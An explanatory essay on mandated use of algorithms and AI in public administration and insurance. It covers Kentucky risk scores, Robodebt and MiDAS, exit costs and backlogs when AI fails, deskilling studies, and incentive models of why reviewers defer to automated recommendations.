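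### The Kentucky law that told judges to look at a score

Kentucky went further in 2011 with House Bill 463, which requires judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. If it is low or moderate, the default is release without an upfront payment, though the judge can find reasons to decide otherwise. The score came from a simple checklist of facts such as past convictions and missed court dates, so it was not AI in the current sense. But the law did require judges to consult it, and researchers have good data on what followed.

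For *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied more than a million criminal cases. Kentucky's pretrial officers were already calculating risk scores, but judges could ignore them until June 2011, when a law required judges to consider them. Stevenson could therefore compare bail decisions before and after the change.

Judges changed how they set bail almost immediately, requiring money less often. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded over the next few years as judges returned to their old habits. Defendants also missed more court dates and committed more crimes before trial. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing regional trends.

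Judges usually departed from the recommendations attached to the score. If they had followed them, about 90% of defendants would have been released immediately without paying. Judges released about 29% on those terms at the first bail decision. Even if everyone in that 29% had a low or moderate score, judges rejected the recommendation for roughly two-thirds of the people it covered.

House Bill 463 also changed other parts of the criminal law, including penalties for drug offences, so some of the changes in Stevenson's comparison may not be due to the score. Lawmakers had intended several of these reforms to reduce the number of people in jail, which if anything makes the small effect on release more striking.

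Judges could easily disagree with the score. They had to give a reason, but a few words to a pretrial officer over the phone were enough, according to the economist Alex Albright's study of the same law, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A similar rule in Polish job centres had the opposite result. From 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. A duty to consult can therefore leave officials almost as free as before or become close to a duty to follow. The wording of the law is a poor guide to which will happen, probably partly because workload and fear of blame also affect what officials do.

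### What Chinese judges have to do

In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case, and that a judge who rejected its recommendation had to explain why in writing. The report drew on an article by Xu Jianfeng, who headed the information centre of the Supreme People's Court. If the report is right, China has the world's largest duty to consult AI, and judges must do extra work whenever they override it.

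The court's published rules, however, permit the use of AI but don't require it. Under its December 2022 opinions on the use of AI in the judicial system, AI may assist judges but may never decide in their place, however advanced it becomes. Users also have the right to choose whether to accept help from AI and to stop using it at any time.

The court may have changed or clarified its policy in the five months between the two. The newspaper may also have confused using AI with an older duty. Since July 2020, Chinese judges have had to search for similar past cases and record the search in the file, but only in certain situations, such as when no clear rule exists. They can do the search with an ordinary database.

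Even with a formal right to decline to use AI, a judge whose court president tracks unusual sentences may prefer to consult the system and agree with it. But nobody has published good evidence on how often Chinese judges decline to use AI or what happens to them afterwards, so the claim that they all must consult it is best treated as unproven.

### When the official cannot disagree

Arkansas came close to imposing a pure duty to follow an algorithm. Nurses there used to judge how many hours of home care a disabled person should get each week. From 2016 they still visited and asked the questions, but an algorithm set the hours from the answers, and the nurses could not change the result. Some people lost a large part of their care. Legal aid lawyers found that the software mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2018 a state judge blocked it because the agency had not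 given the public proper notice of the change.

In Abu Dhabi, some decisions no longer involve an official or even an application. The emirate's TAMM platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments before they expire, according to WAM. It also processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from sorting messages to deciding cases. WAM mentions human oversight "where required" but doesn't specify when it is required.

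Automatic renewal is one of the safer uses of a machine that decides alone, because it lets people keep something they probably want. If the machine renews a fishing licence by mistake, someone can cancel the licence. But a system that cuts benefits or accuses people of fraud can do serious damage before anyone reviews the case.

### The case for a duty to automate

Coglianese and Lobel (2024) suggest in *Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance* that constitutional values may support a claim to have government use AI tools. Lawyers who write about government AI usually focus on protecting people from it, and some see a right to a human decision. Lobel argues more directly in her essay on automation rights that agencies have a constitutional duty to ensure good government, so they should automate when a system is more efficient and better at achieving public goals.

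The argument for using AI in government decisions starts with human error. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point to well-documented errors and biases in how individuals and groups make decisions, some of which have led to tragedies. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, adds that responsible use of machine learning could serve administrative law's core values of expertise and democratic accountability better than current practice does. If two clerks treat identical families differently, for example, neither family can easily find out, but an agency could check by running both cases through the same software.

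One of Lobel's examples shows the appeal of automation. Many American states let people with old convictions clear their records, but only if they apply. The law professors J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that just 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan had done so within five years. The paperwork kept the rest from doing so. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2018 that makes the state seal many records automatically, and Michigan later did something similar. These laws require states to automate, and they seem to have turned few people against automation, but the job needs only simple rules, not AI.

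Sealing a record is an easy case because the entitlement is clear and the decision favours the person. Many government decisions, such as whether a parent is neglecting a child, involve discretion, and people disagree about what a better decision would be. Lobel cites research by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved child welfare caseworkers' decisions. That supports giving caseworkers the tools, but it doesn't show that the tools would do better alone.

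*Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers* raises a constitutional objection to replacing career officials with software. These officials can slow down or resist an unlawful instruction from the head of their agency, and replacing them removes that check. An agency could then become more accurate but also more dangerous under a head who misuses it, and comparing error rates would not reveal that danger.

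The duty is also conditional, since Coglianese and Lobel ask agencies to deploy AI with care and only where it does better, which someone has to establish. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies have people decide a random sample of cases and compare the results with the machine's. This would give courts and the public a test they could understand. It would also keep some officials practised at deciding cases, although a 1% sample would provide enough work for only a few.

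### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two earlier systems show what can happen when an agency automates without such a test. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counted A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was unemployed, and the agency asked her to repay benefits she was entitled to. The debt stood unless she could find her old payslips to disprove it.

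Officials had previously investigated around 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought with help from a legal aid service. In a later class action, a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. Some of these people may really have been overpaid, but the government had no lawful proof of it, so these figures are not an error rate. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

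Michigan's system, MiDAS, checked unemployment claims for fraud. It, too, could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period and flag the mismatch with her weekly claims as suspicious. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked. If someone did not reply in time, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case. She then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

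The state later reviewed these fraud findings. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS made alone between October 2013 and August 2015, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which an official took some part, 44% were wrong. The error rate was lower when an official was involved, but still too high for that involvement to be much of a safeguard.

Claimants and a trade union forced the change in Michigan. They sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone later that year. The state finished its review in 2017, and claimants seeking damages waited until 2022 for a $20 million settlement.

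Michigan could have run Engstrom and Ho's test at little cost by giving officials a random 100 of the cases that MiDAS was about to decide, and enough time to investigate them properly. About 85 would have turned out not to be fraud. The agency could have learned this within weeks instead of four years.

Both systems applied simple, bad rules that people had written, and neither used anything like current AI. A modern system might avoid the averaging mistake by reading a claimant's payslips and working out her income for each fortnight. It wouldn't help if the department told it to average her income instead, which is what officials chose to do at Robodebt and then defended.

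Other parts of the story apply more directly to AI. One wrong assumption reached hundreds of thousands of people because no official had to apply it case by case. The burden of proof moved to claimants, many of whom paid because they had no lawyer. Errors could be harder to correct with current AI. Carney could see exactly which step was wrong, whereas the reasons for a learned model's output are much harder to see. The model's errors may also follow no single pattern, so we could learn little about one claimant's case from another's successful challenge.

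Because these systems are simple, they can also fall outside the rules on AI. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A federal agency that rebuilt MiDAS today would probably not have to do any of the testing or human review that M-25-21 requires, although other laws would still protect the people it accused.

### How an office loses the ability to work without AI

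A government office can end up unable to work without AI even if nobody orders it to use any. Ministers might cut staff because they expect savings, managers might then set workloads that can't be met without software, and applicants might start filing with AI, which would add to the work. The evidence for this sequence is uneven.

Ministers expect savings from AI. *Keir Starmer presses home AI plans for government* (Horton, 2025) reports that Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, put the available savings and productivity gains at up to £45 billion, and that his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it was "almost certain" that civil service numbers would go down. The government also plans to cut the civil service's operating costs by 15% by the end of the decade (Government Transformation, *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*), though not all of that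 cut is supposed to come from AI.

Civil servants report saving much less time with AI than forecasts predict. According to research that the UK government has promoted, they spend about 30 minutes a day on e-mail and AI could cut that by over 70%, which would save each of them about an hour and three-quarters a week. Yet only around 26% of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. If those 26% each saved exactly one hour of a 37-hour week and nobody else saved anything, the service would gain 0.7% of its working time. The real figure is higher, because some save more, but it would have to be many times higher to offset a 15% cut.

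The results also depend on the task. A trial of the AI tool Redbox at the business and trade department found that it sped up research but slowed data analysis, according to Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*. Civil Service World notes that departments that mostly deal with the public in person report the smallest time savings, since a work coach with back-to-back appointments, for example, has little work that AI could shorten.

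Britain has announced the cuts but not yet made them. The civil service had more than 442,000 full-time staff last year, up from about 383,000 in 2021, according to Head Topics' *Civil Service Bans AI-Generated Applications and Reinstates Face-to-Face Interviews*. Michigan is a better example of staff leaving too early. Its unemployment agency reportedly lost about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced MiDAS, so it had fewer people to answer the phone when the fraud findings went out. An American report on government algorithms, whose summary StratML reproduces, warned that badly managed AI could "hollow out the human expertise inside agencies" while bringing little benefit.

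The evidence that workloads then rise to machine speed is weaker. Robodebt's 20,000 discrepancies a week were certainly more than its officials could have investigated by hand. But Australia could stop the scheme without interrupting anyone's benefits, because chasing these debts was an extra task. If an office used AI to approve the payments themselves, stopping it would create a backlog from the first day. In the Emirates, departments now have to adopt AI quickly, which may lead them to promise the public faster decisions. No government discussed here is known to have set a legal deadline that people could not meet without AI, so this part remains conjecture.

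The British civil service found that job applicants were using tools such as ChatGPT to produce hundreds of generic applications, and that some "candidates" in video interviews were bots, Head Topics reports. It plans to drop personal statements and bring back face-to-face interviews for its flagship recruitment schemes, rather than buy software to sift the applications.

A recruiter can do that because she only has to meet those who reach the final stage. A housing benefit office can't interview every claimant, so if each claim arrives with 30 pages of fluent argument, the clerk has to read them or let a machine summarise them. It is unclear whether benefit offices are receiving many such claims yet.

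## When use becomes dependence

An office becomes dependent on AI when the *exit cost* grows too high to bear. The exit cost is everything the office would lose or spend if it stopped using AI, including the time it would need to rebuild the alternative.

### What an office would have to rebuild

An office can measure the parts of its exit cost separately. The times below are rough estimates, and they vary a lot between trades.

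| Loss | How to measure it | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Skill among remaining staff | Give them a sample of cases without AI and compare speed and errors | Days to months of practice |
| Trained staff | Count the people who could decide cases unaided tomorrow | About a year for a caseworker, ten or more for a radiologist |
| Records and procedures | Ask a newcomer to decide an old case using only the file and the manual | Weeks if somebody remembers the method, perhaps never if nobody does |
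| Work organised around people | Switch the system off for a day and list what stops | Months, or longer if a law has to change |
| Freedom to change supplier | Move a sample of cases to another system and time it | Days to a year |

Trained staff usually take the longest to replace. An office can advertise jobs at once, but somebody has to teach the recruits, so the last few people who know the work are needed for training as well as for deciding cases. If a hospital's specialists disappeared, as Froomkin and colleagues fear, it would have nobody to teach new ones.

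Redesigning work around AI can also create dependence, and this is easier to overlook than the loss of skills. Suppose a benefits office used to ask applicants to add up their own income, and now asks them to upload photographs of their payslips for an AI system to read. If the system stops working, a clerk has to read a dozen photographs per claim. She will be slower than she was before the office had AI, even if she still has all her old skills.

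### A backlog of 175,000 cases

In an invented example, 100 caseworkers each decide ten cases a day, or 1,000 in total. The office buys an AI system and keeps only thirty caseworkers, who still decide 1,000 cases a day with its help. When the system stops working, the thirty can decide only 300 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 700 a day. If replacements take 250 working days to train, the backlog reaches 175,000 cases.

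In general, the backlog is

$$(A - nr)\,T,$$

where $A$ is the number of cases arriving each day, $n$ is the number of trained staff, $r$ is the number each can decide unaided, and $T$ is the number of working days until normal capacity returns.

When the seventy new caseworkers start, the office can decide 1,000 cases a day. That only matches the number of new cases coming in, so the backlog stays at 175,000. If the office decides cases in order, a person who applies that day will wait 175 working days, or about eight months. To clear the backlog within another year, the office would need seventy more caseworkers on top of the original hundred.

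| Arrangement | Days to recover | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 staff, one supplier | 250 | 175,000 |
| 60 staff, one supplier | 250 | 100,000 |
| 30 staff, 70 former caseworkers on call | 20 | 14,000 |
| 30 staff, second supplier | 10 | 7,000 |
| 60 staff, second supplier | 10 | 4,000 |

Keeping sixty staff gives up three-sevenths of the salaries the office hoped to save, and the backlog still reaches 100,000 cases. If the office can tolerate a backlog of at most 10,000, it would need 96 trained people to get through 250 days. No office that bought AI to save money will keep that many, so it has to shorten the recovery instead. It can do that with little staff time by giving refresher training to former caseworkers now in other jobs in the department. Five days a year for all seventy would use about as much time as 1.4 full-time jobs, although their new teams would lose them in an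 emergency.

A second supplier is the best option in the table only if it keeps working when the first one fails. If there is a one in ten chance that both stop together, because they use the same data centre or because a court forbids this use of AI altogether, the expected backlog with thirty staff is 23,800 cases. The chance of both failing accounts for 17,500 of those. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise warn that when organisations buy the same AI systems, a shared weakness can disrupt all of them at once.

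In this example, lost skill adds less to the backlog than lost staff. If the thirty remaining staff were out of practice and could each decide only seven cases a day, the backlog would reach 197,500 instead of 175,000. They might also make more mistakes, which the calculation leaves out.

### Do people lose their skill?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out adenomas in late 2021. Doctors there then used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in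 the three months afterwards.

The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from the waiting list. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre in the UK that tiredness or shorter appointments could explain the lower detection rate (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

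Two other results make it harder to blame lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change, a point *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists among the published criticisms. When doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the AI helped and doctors had only become worse at working without it, the rate with AI should have been higher than the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive, but a general decline from overwork would produce the same numbers.

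*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

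| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it.

The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and two of them performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian ones had stopped. On that reading, doctors pay less attention while they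 expect help and recover once it is gone. That would make it easier to stop using AI, because doctors should regain a habit of attention faster than a lost skill.

Other colonoscopy studies point the same way but don't settle the question. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, and a commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but they studied only six doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

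### Skills that people never learn

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on programmers who had to use an unfamiliar code library called Trio. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, says it gave 52 mostly junior engineers a coding task and then a quiz. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, those with an AI assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. They were also not significantly faster at the task.

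Participants who asked the assistant for explanations understood more than those who only had it write code. But participants chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The study was also small and measured learning over a single session.

None of these programmers lost a skill, because none of them knew Trio beforehand. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on how people use AI show them drawing on skill they already have, but not whether they are gaining more. Our office could seem to work well for years while its older clerks catch the system's mistakes, then find when they retire that the younger clerks meant to replace them never learned how.

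Larger experiments have found a similar effect within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some use a chatbot that had the solutions, and then took it away without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 57% right and the control group 74%. This first experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not weak participants who had copied answers from the chatbot.

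Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a test at the start and repeating the experiment on 585 people. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with people who had been given AI help getting 71% right and the control group 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as the control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which making help cheaper led people to ask for more of it, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

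The participants were not paid for correct answers and may just have been annoyed to lose the chatbot. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that results like these do not establish durable skill loss, and it cites a study that found no later loss. In another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people did much better at follow-up work if they had stayed engaged with the task while using AI. How an employer tells staff to use AI may therefore matter as much as whether it requires them to use it.

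Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that few people worry that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable and most errors do little harm. Language models are less reliable and take over many more kinds of thinking. A company that runs a language model can also cut off all its users overnight, which a calculator's maker can't do.

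### How pilots stay in practice

Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades by making practice compulsory. In the United States, a pilot may carry passengers only if she has made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, handling the controls herself. To fly in cloud, she must also have practised instrument approaches within the previous six months. Airlines also test their pilots in simulators. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, after flight data showed more errors in manual flying.

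Flying by hand seems to be a durable skill. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a mathematical model of forgetting to data from four fields and estimated that the fastest rate of decay was roughly 25 times the slowest. Physical skills such as flying faded slowly, while weakly learned knowledge faded quickly. The estimates rely partly on the disputed Polish study.

But practising the controls does not preserve every skill a pilot needs. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up reasonably well, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing instrument failures. A caseworker's job consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking, so requiring her to type up a few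 decisions by hand each month would not preserve the skills she needs.

Pilots also need practice at taking over suddenly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. The investigators recommended regular exercises in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude.

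### What happened when AI stopped

The best-studied sudden withdrawal of a chatbot happened in Italy. The country's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until April 28. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. They initially reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools to bypass the block rose.

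However, their later analysis of a larger sample found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones got through less routine work. Neither result looks like dependence, but in early 2023 programmers mostly asked ChatGPT for snippets of code. An engineer whose AI agents now write most of her code changes would lose more if they became unavailable.

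*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) recounts a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre support staff who received suggested replies from an AI system. During outages, the staff still worked faster than they had before the system arrived, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The company still employed these staff, so the outages show what happens to workers' skills when AI stops, but not what happens if it stops after the workers have gone.

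Since then, there have been more large outages than good studies of them. ChatGPT was down or unreliable for much of June 10, 2025. On November 18, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and its rival Claude unavailable to many users. A Claude subscription kept as a backup for ChatGPT would not have helped them that morning. AI companies publish how long their outages last, but they rarely know whether customers switched to a rival, did the work by hand or waited.

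In 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for longer, about 18 days. Many could have switched to other companies' models, which stayed on sale, but there appears to be no reliable public count of how many did or how quickly. For our office, 18 days is about 13 working days. With thirty staff and no second supplier, it would have 9,100 cases waiting when access returned, which would be unpleasant but probably bearable.

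Even if every customer had switched to another company's AI within an hour, that would only have shown that they did not depend on Anthropic, and they might still have depended on AI. Switching is also harder for a benefits office than for a programmer, because the office should test a new system on its own cases before using it for real claimants.

An organisation can keep working through a conventional computer failure if it still has its staff. In May 2021 criminals disabled the computer systems of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. Care was slower and riskier, but the nurses and doctors were still there to provide it.

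### Keeping a way out

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing work to AI does not make dependence permanent while people still have realistic replacements for it. But replacements cost money every year, and most years nobody needs them, so they are an obvious thing to cut when budgets are tight.

**Regular unaided work.** Our office could have staff decide 5% of cases, or 50 a day, without AI. This would take five caseworkers' time, and the office would need about four more people than it has now. All its staff would stay in practice and managers would learn how fast they work unaided, but this would not replace the missing seventy staff. The written manual also needs updating whenever the benefit rules change, and clerks who seldom use it may not notice that it is out of date.

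A drill that switches the system off for a day reveals missing forms and forgotten passwords, but it leaves our office with 700 undecided cases to work off. It reveals little about the fiftieth day of a real failure, when staff are exhausted and claimants are calling about late payments. Managers may also schedule drills for quiet days.

An office can change supplier only if it can take its records in a form that another system can read. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move and will ban switching charges from January 2027. But a supplier doesn't have to hand over its trade secrets, so if it has spent three years adjusting its software to an office's cases, the office may get its files back without those adjustments.

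**Exit plans.** Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to plan for losing important technology suppliers. A bank that relies on an outside system for a critical function must identify alternatives and have a documented, tested plan for leaving. Its contract must require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. The act covers technology services in general, but it is probably the closest existing law to a requirement that organizations be able to stop using AI.

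The Act's main weakness as a safeguard against dependence is that a bank can comply by planning to move from one AI supplier to another, without keeping anyone who could assess a loan by hand. A transition period also helps little if the supplier has gone bankrupt or a court has ordered it to stop. The Act applies to finance, so a benefits office that pays people's rent has no such duty under it.

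Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. An office that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. It has to pay for the computers and for people who can maintain and secure them, and the model may be weaker than the best ones that companies keep private. The office also has to test the model and have it ready to decide claims before an emergency.

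An open-weight model protects the office from its supplier, but it doesn't help if AI systems in general turn out to make a kind of mistake the office cannot accept, or if the law changes to forbid the use of AI. In either case the office would need people who can do the work, and keeping them costs less than replacing them after they leave.

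## Human oversight when people must use AI

An office that keeps trained staff can have them check its AI system's decisions. This is *human oversight*, in which a person reviews a system's outputs and has authority to reject them or stop the system. Many laws treat it as the main protection for people who cannot refuse an automated system, such as a claimant whose file must go through one. But a reviewer's right to override a recommendation helps the claimant only if the reviewer can tell when the recommendation is wrong and is able in practice to reject it.

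### What a reviewer needs

To change an outcome, a reviewer needs independent information, competence, time, authority and protection from punishment. Compulsory use of AI can take away each of these, even if the reviewer keeps the formal right to override the AI.

A clerk has independent information if she can learn about a claim from a source other than the system. If her office gives her an AI summary in place of the original documents, and the system has misread a payslip, the summary will repeat the mistake and the recommendation will look sensible.

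A clerk is competent to review an AI's decision on a claim if she could decide the claim herself. Clerks who have always worked with AI may never have learned to do that. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) argues that reviewers need rigorous training and enough authority to challenge an output. But a course won't help her much if she never decides a claim without AI.

Time is easier to measure. The clerk from the first example closes fifteen files a week on her own, so in a 37-hour week a proper decision takes her about two and a half hours. Her colleagues each close sixty, which leaves 37 minutes a file. If she also has to close sixty and decides six of them properly, she has about 25 minutes for each of the others.

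She may also have less authority than she appears to. She may be able to reject one recommendation but not to stop the system when she finds the same mistake in every claim from a self-employed person. If a supervisor must sign each override, only the supervisor has the authority to overrule the system.

A reviewer who lacks any one of these things can achieve very little. Suppose the clerk has time to study one file in four, notices 60% of the wrong recommendations in those files, and dares to reject half of the ones she notices. She then corrects

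$$0.25 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 7.5\%$$

of the system's mistakes. Perfect training, which would let her notice every mistake in the files she studies, would raise this only to 12.5%.

### Why a reviewer follows advice she thinks is wrong

Suppose the clerk studies a claim and thinks there is a 60% chance that the system's recommendation is wrong. If she overrides a correct recommendation, she faces 10 units of trouble, because she has to explain why she ignored an approved tool. If she follows a wrong one, she faces only 2, because she can say that she did what the system recommended.

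She thinks the system has a 40% chance of being right. Wrongly overriding it carries a loss of 10, so the expected loss from overriding is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Wrongly following it carries a loss of 2, so the expected loss from following is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. She therefore follows the recommendation even though she thinks it is probably wrong and nobody has forbidden her to reject it.

In general, let $p$ be the chance that the system is wrong, $C_O$ the cost to her of a wrong override, and $C_F$ the cost of wrongly following. She overrides only if $(1-p)\,C_O < p\,C_F$, which is the same as

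$$p > \frac{C_O}{C_O + C_F}.$$

With penalties of 10 and 2, she has to be more than 83% sure that the system is wrong. Her manager can change her decision by changing either penalty.

| What the manager does | Expected cost of overriding | Expected cost of following | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps penalties of 10 and 2 | 4 | 1.2 | Follow |
| Cuts the penalty for a wrong override to 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Override |
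| Raises the penalty for wrongly following to 10 | 4 | 6 | Override |
| Sets both penalties at 5 | 2 | 3 | Override |
| Sets both at 5 but adds paperwork costing 1.5 to each override | 3.5 | 3 | Follow |

Paperwork can therefore undo the effect of fair penalties. Kentucky's judges could reject a risk score with a few words over the phone, and they often did. A judge who must justify each rejection in writing, as Chinese judges reportedly did, has to do extra work to disagree, even when she is right.

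Managers can also overcorrect. If the penalty were 10 for wrongly following the system and 2 for wrongly overriding it, the clerk would override whenever she thought the chance of a mistake was above 17%, and she would reject many good recommendations. The best ratio depends on how each mistake affects the claimant. When the system recommends refusing a family's benefit, wrongly following it should carry the larger penalty, because the family may lose their home. When it recommends paying, the larger penalty could reasonably be for a wrong override.

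Equal penalties don't have equal effects if managers discover one kind of mistake more often than the other. Every override appears in the office's records, but managers may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the family appeals. Suppose the penalty for either mistake is 10, but managers learn of only one in ten cases in which the clerk wrongly followed the recommendation. Her expected penalty for following drops to 0.6, while her expected penalty for overriding is still 4. To fix this, the office has to check a sample of the recommendations its staff accepted, as well as those they rejected.

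The example's clerk cares only about blame, while many real clerks would take some trouble to keep a family housed. But experiments suggest that what people have to answer for affects how they check a machine. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students in a simulated flight task that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer mistakes from trusting the automated aid than students who had nothing to account for.

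### The nH Predict lawsuit

The American insurer UnitedHealth Group faces a lawsuit over very similar pressure. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT, in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length and then tightened it to 1%. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Employees held to that target could hardly act on their own view of a patient, even if the rules let them recommend more days.

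The families of two patients who had died sued the same month. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the program overrode doctors' decisions and that the company disciplined employees who departed from the program's predictions. They also claim that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these denials but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% is not an error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 0.2% matters for the blame calculation because, if that figure is right, an employee who wrongly cuts off care will almost never hear about it.

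UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, said the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. The company says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

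The judge found that federal law blocked several of the families' claims but let their contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The case could therefore test whether a doctor who signs off on a prediction has made a decision. The order, issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend this care. It also covers the company's internal AI review board. These records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

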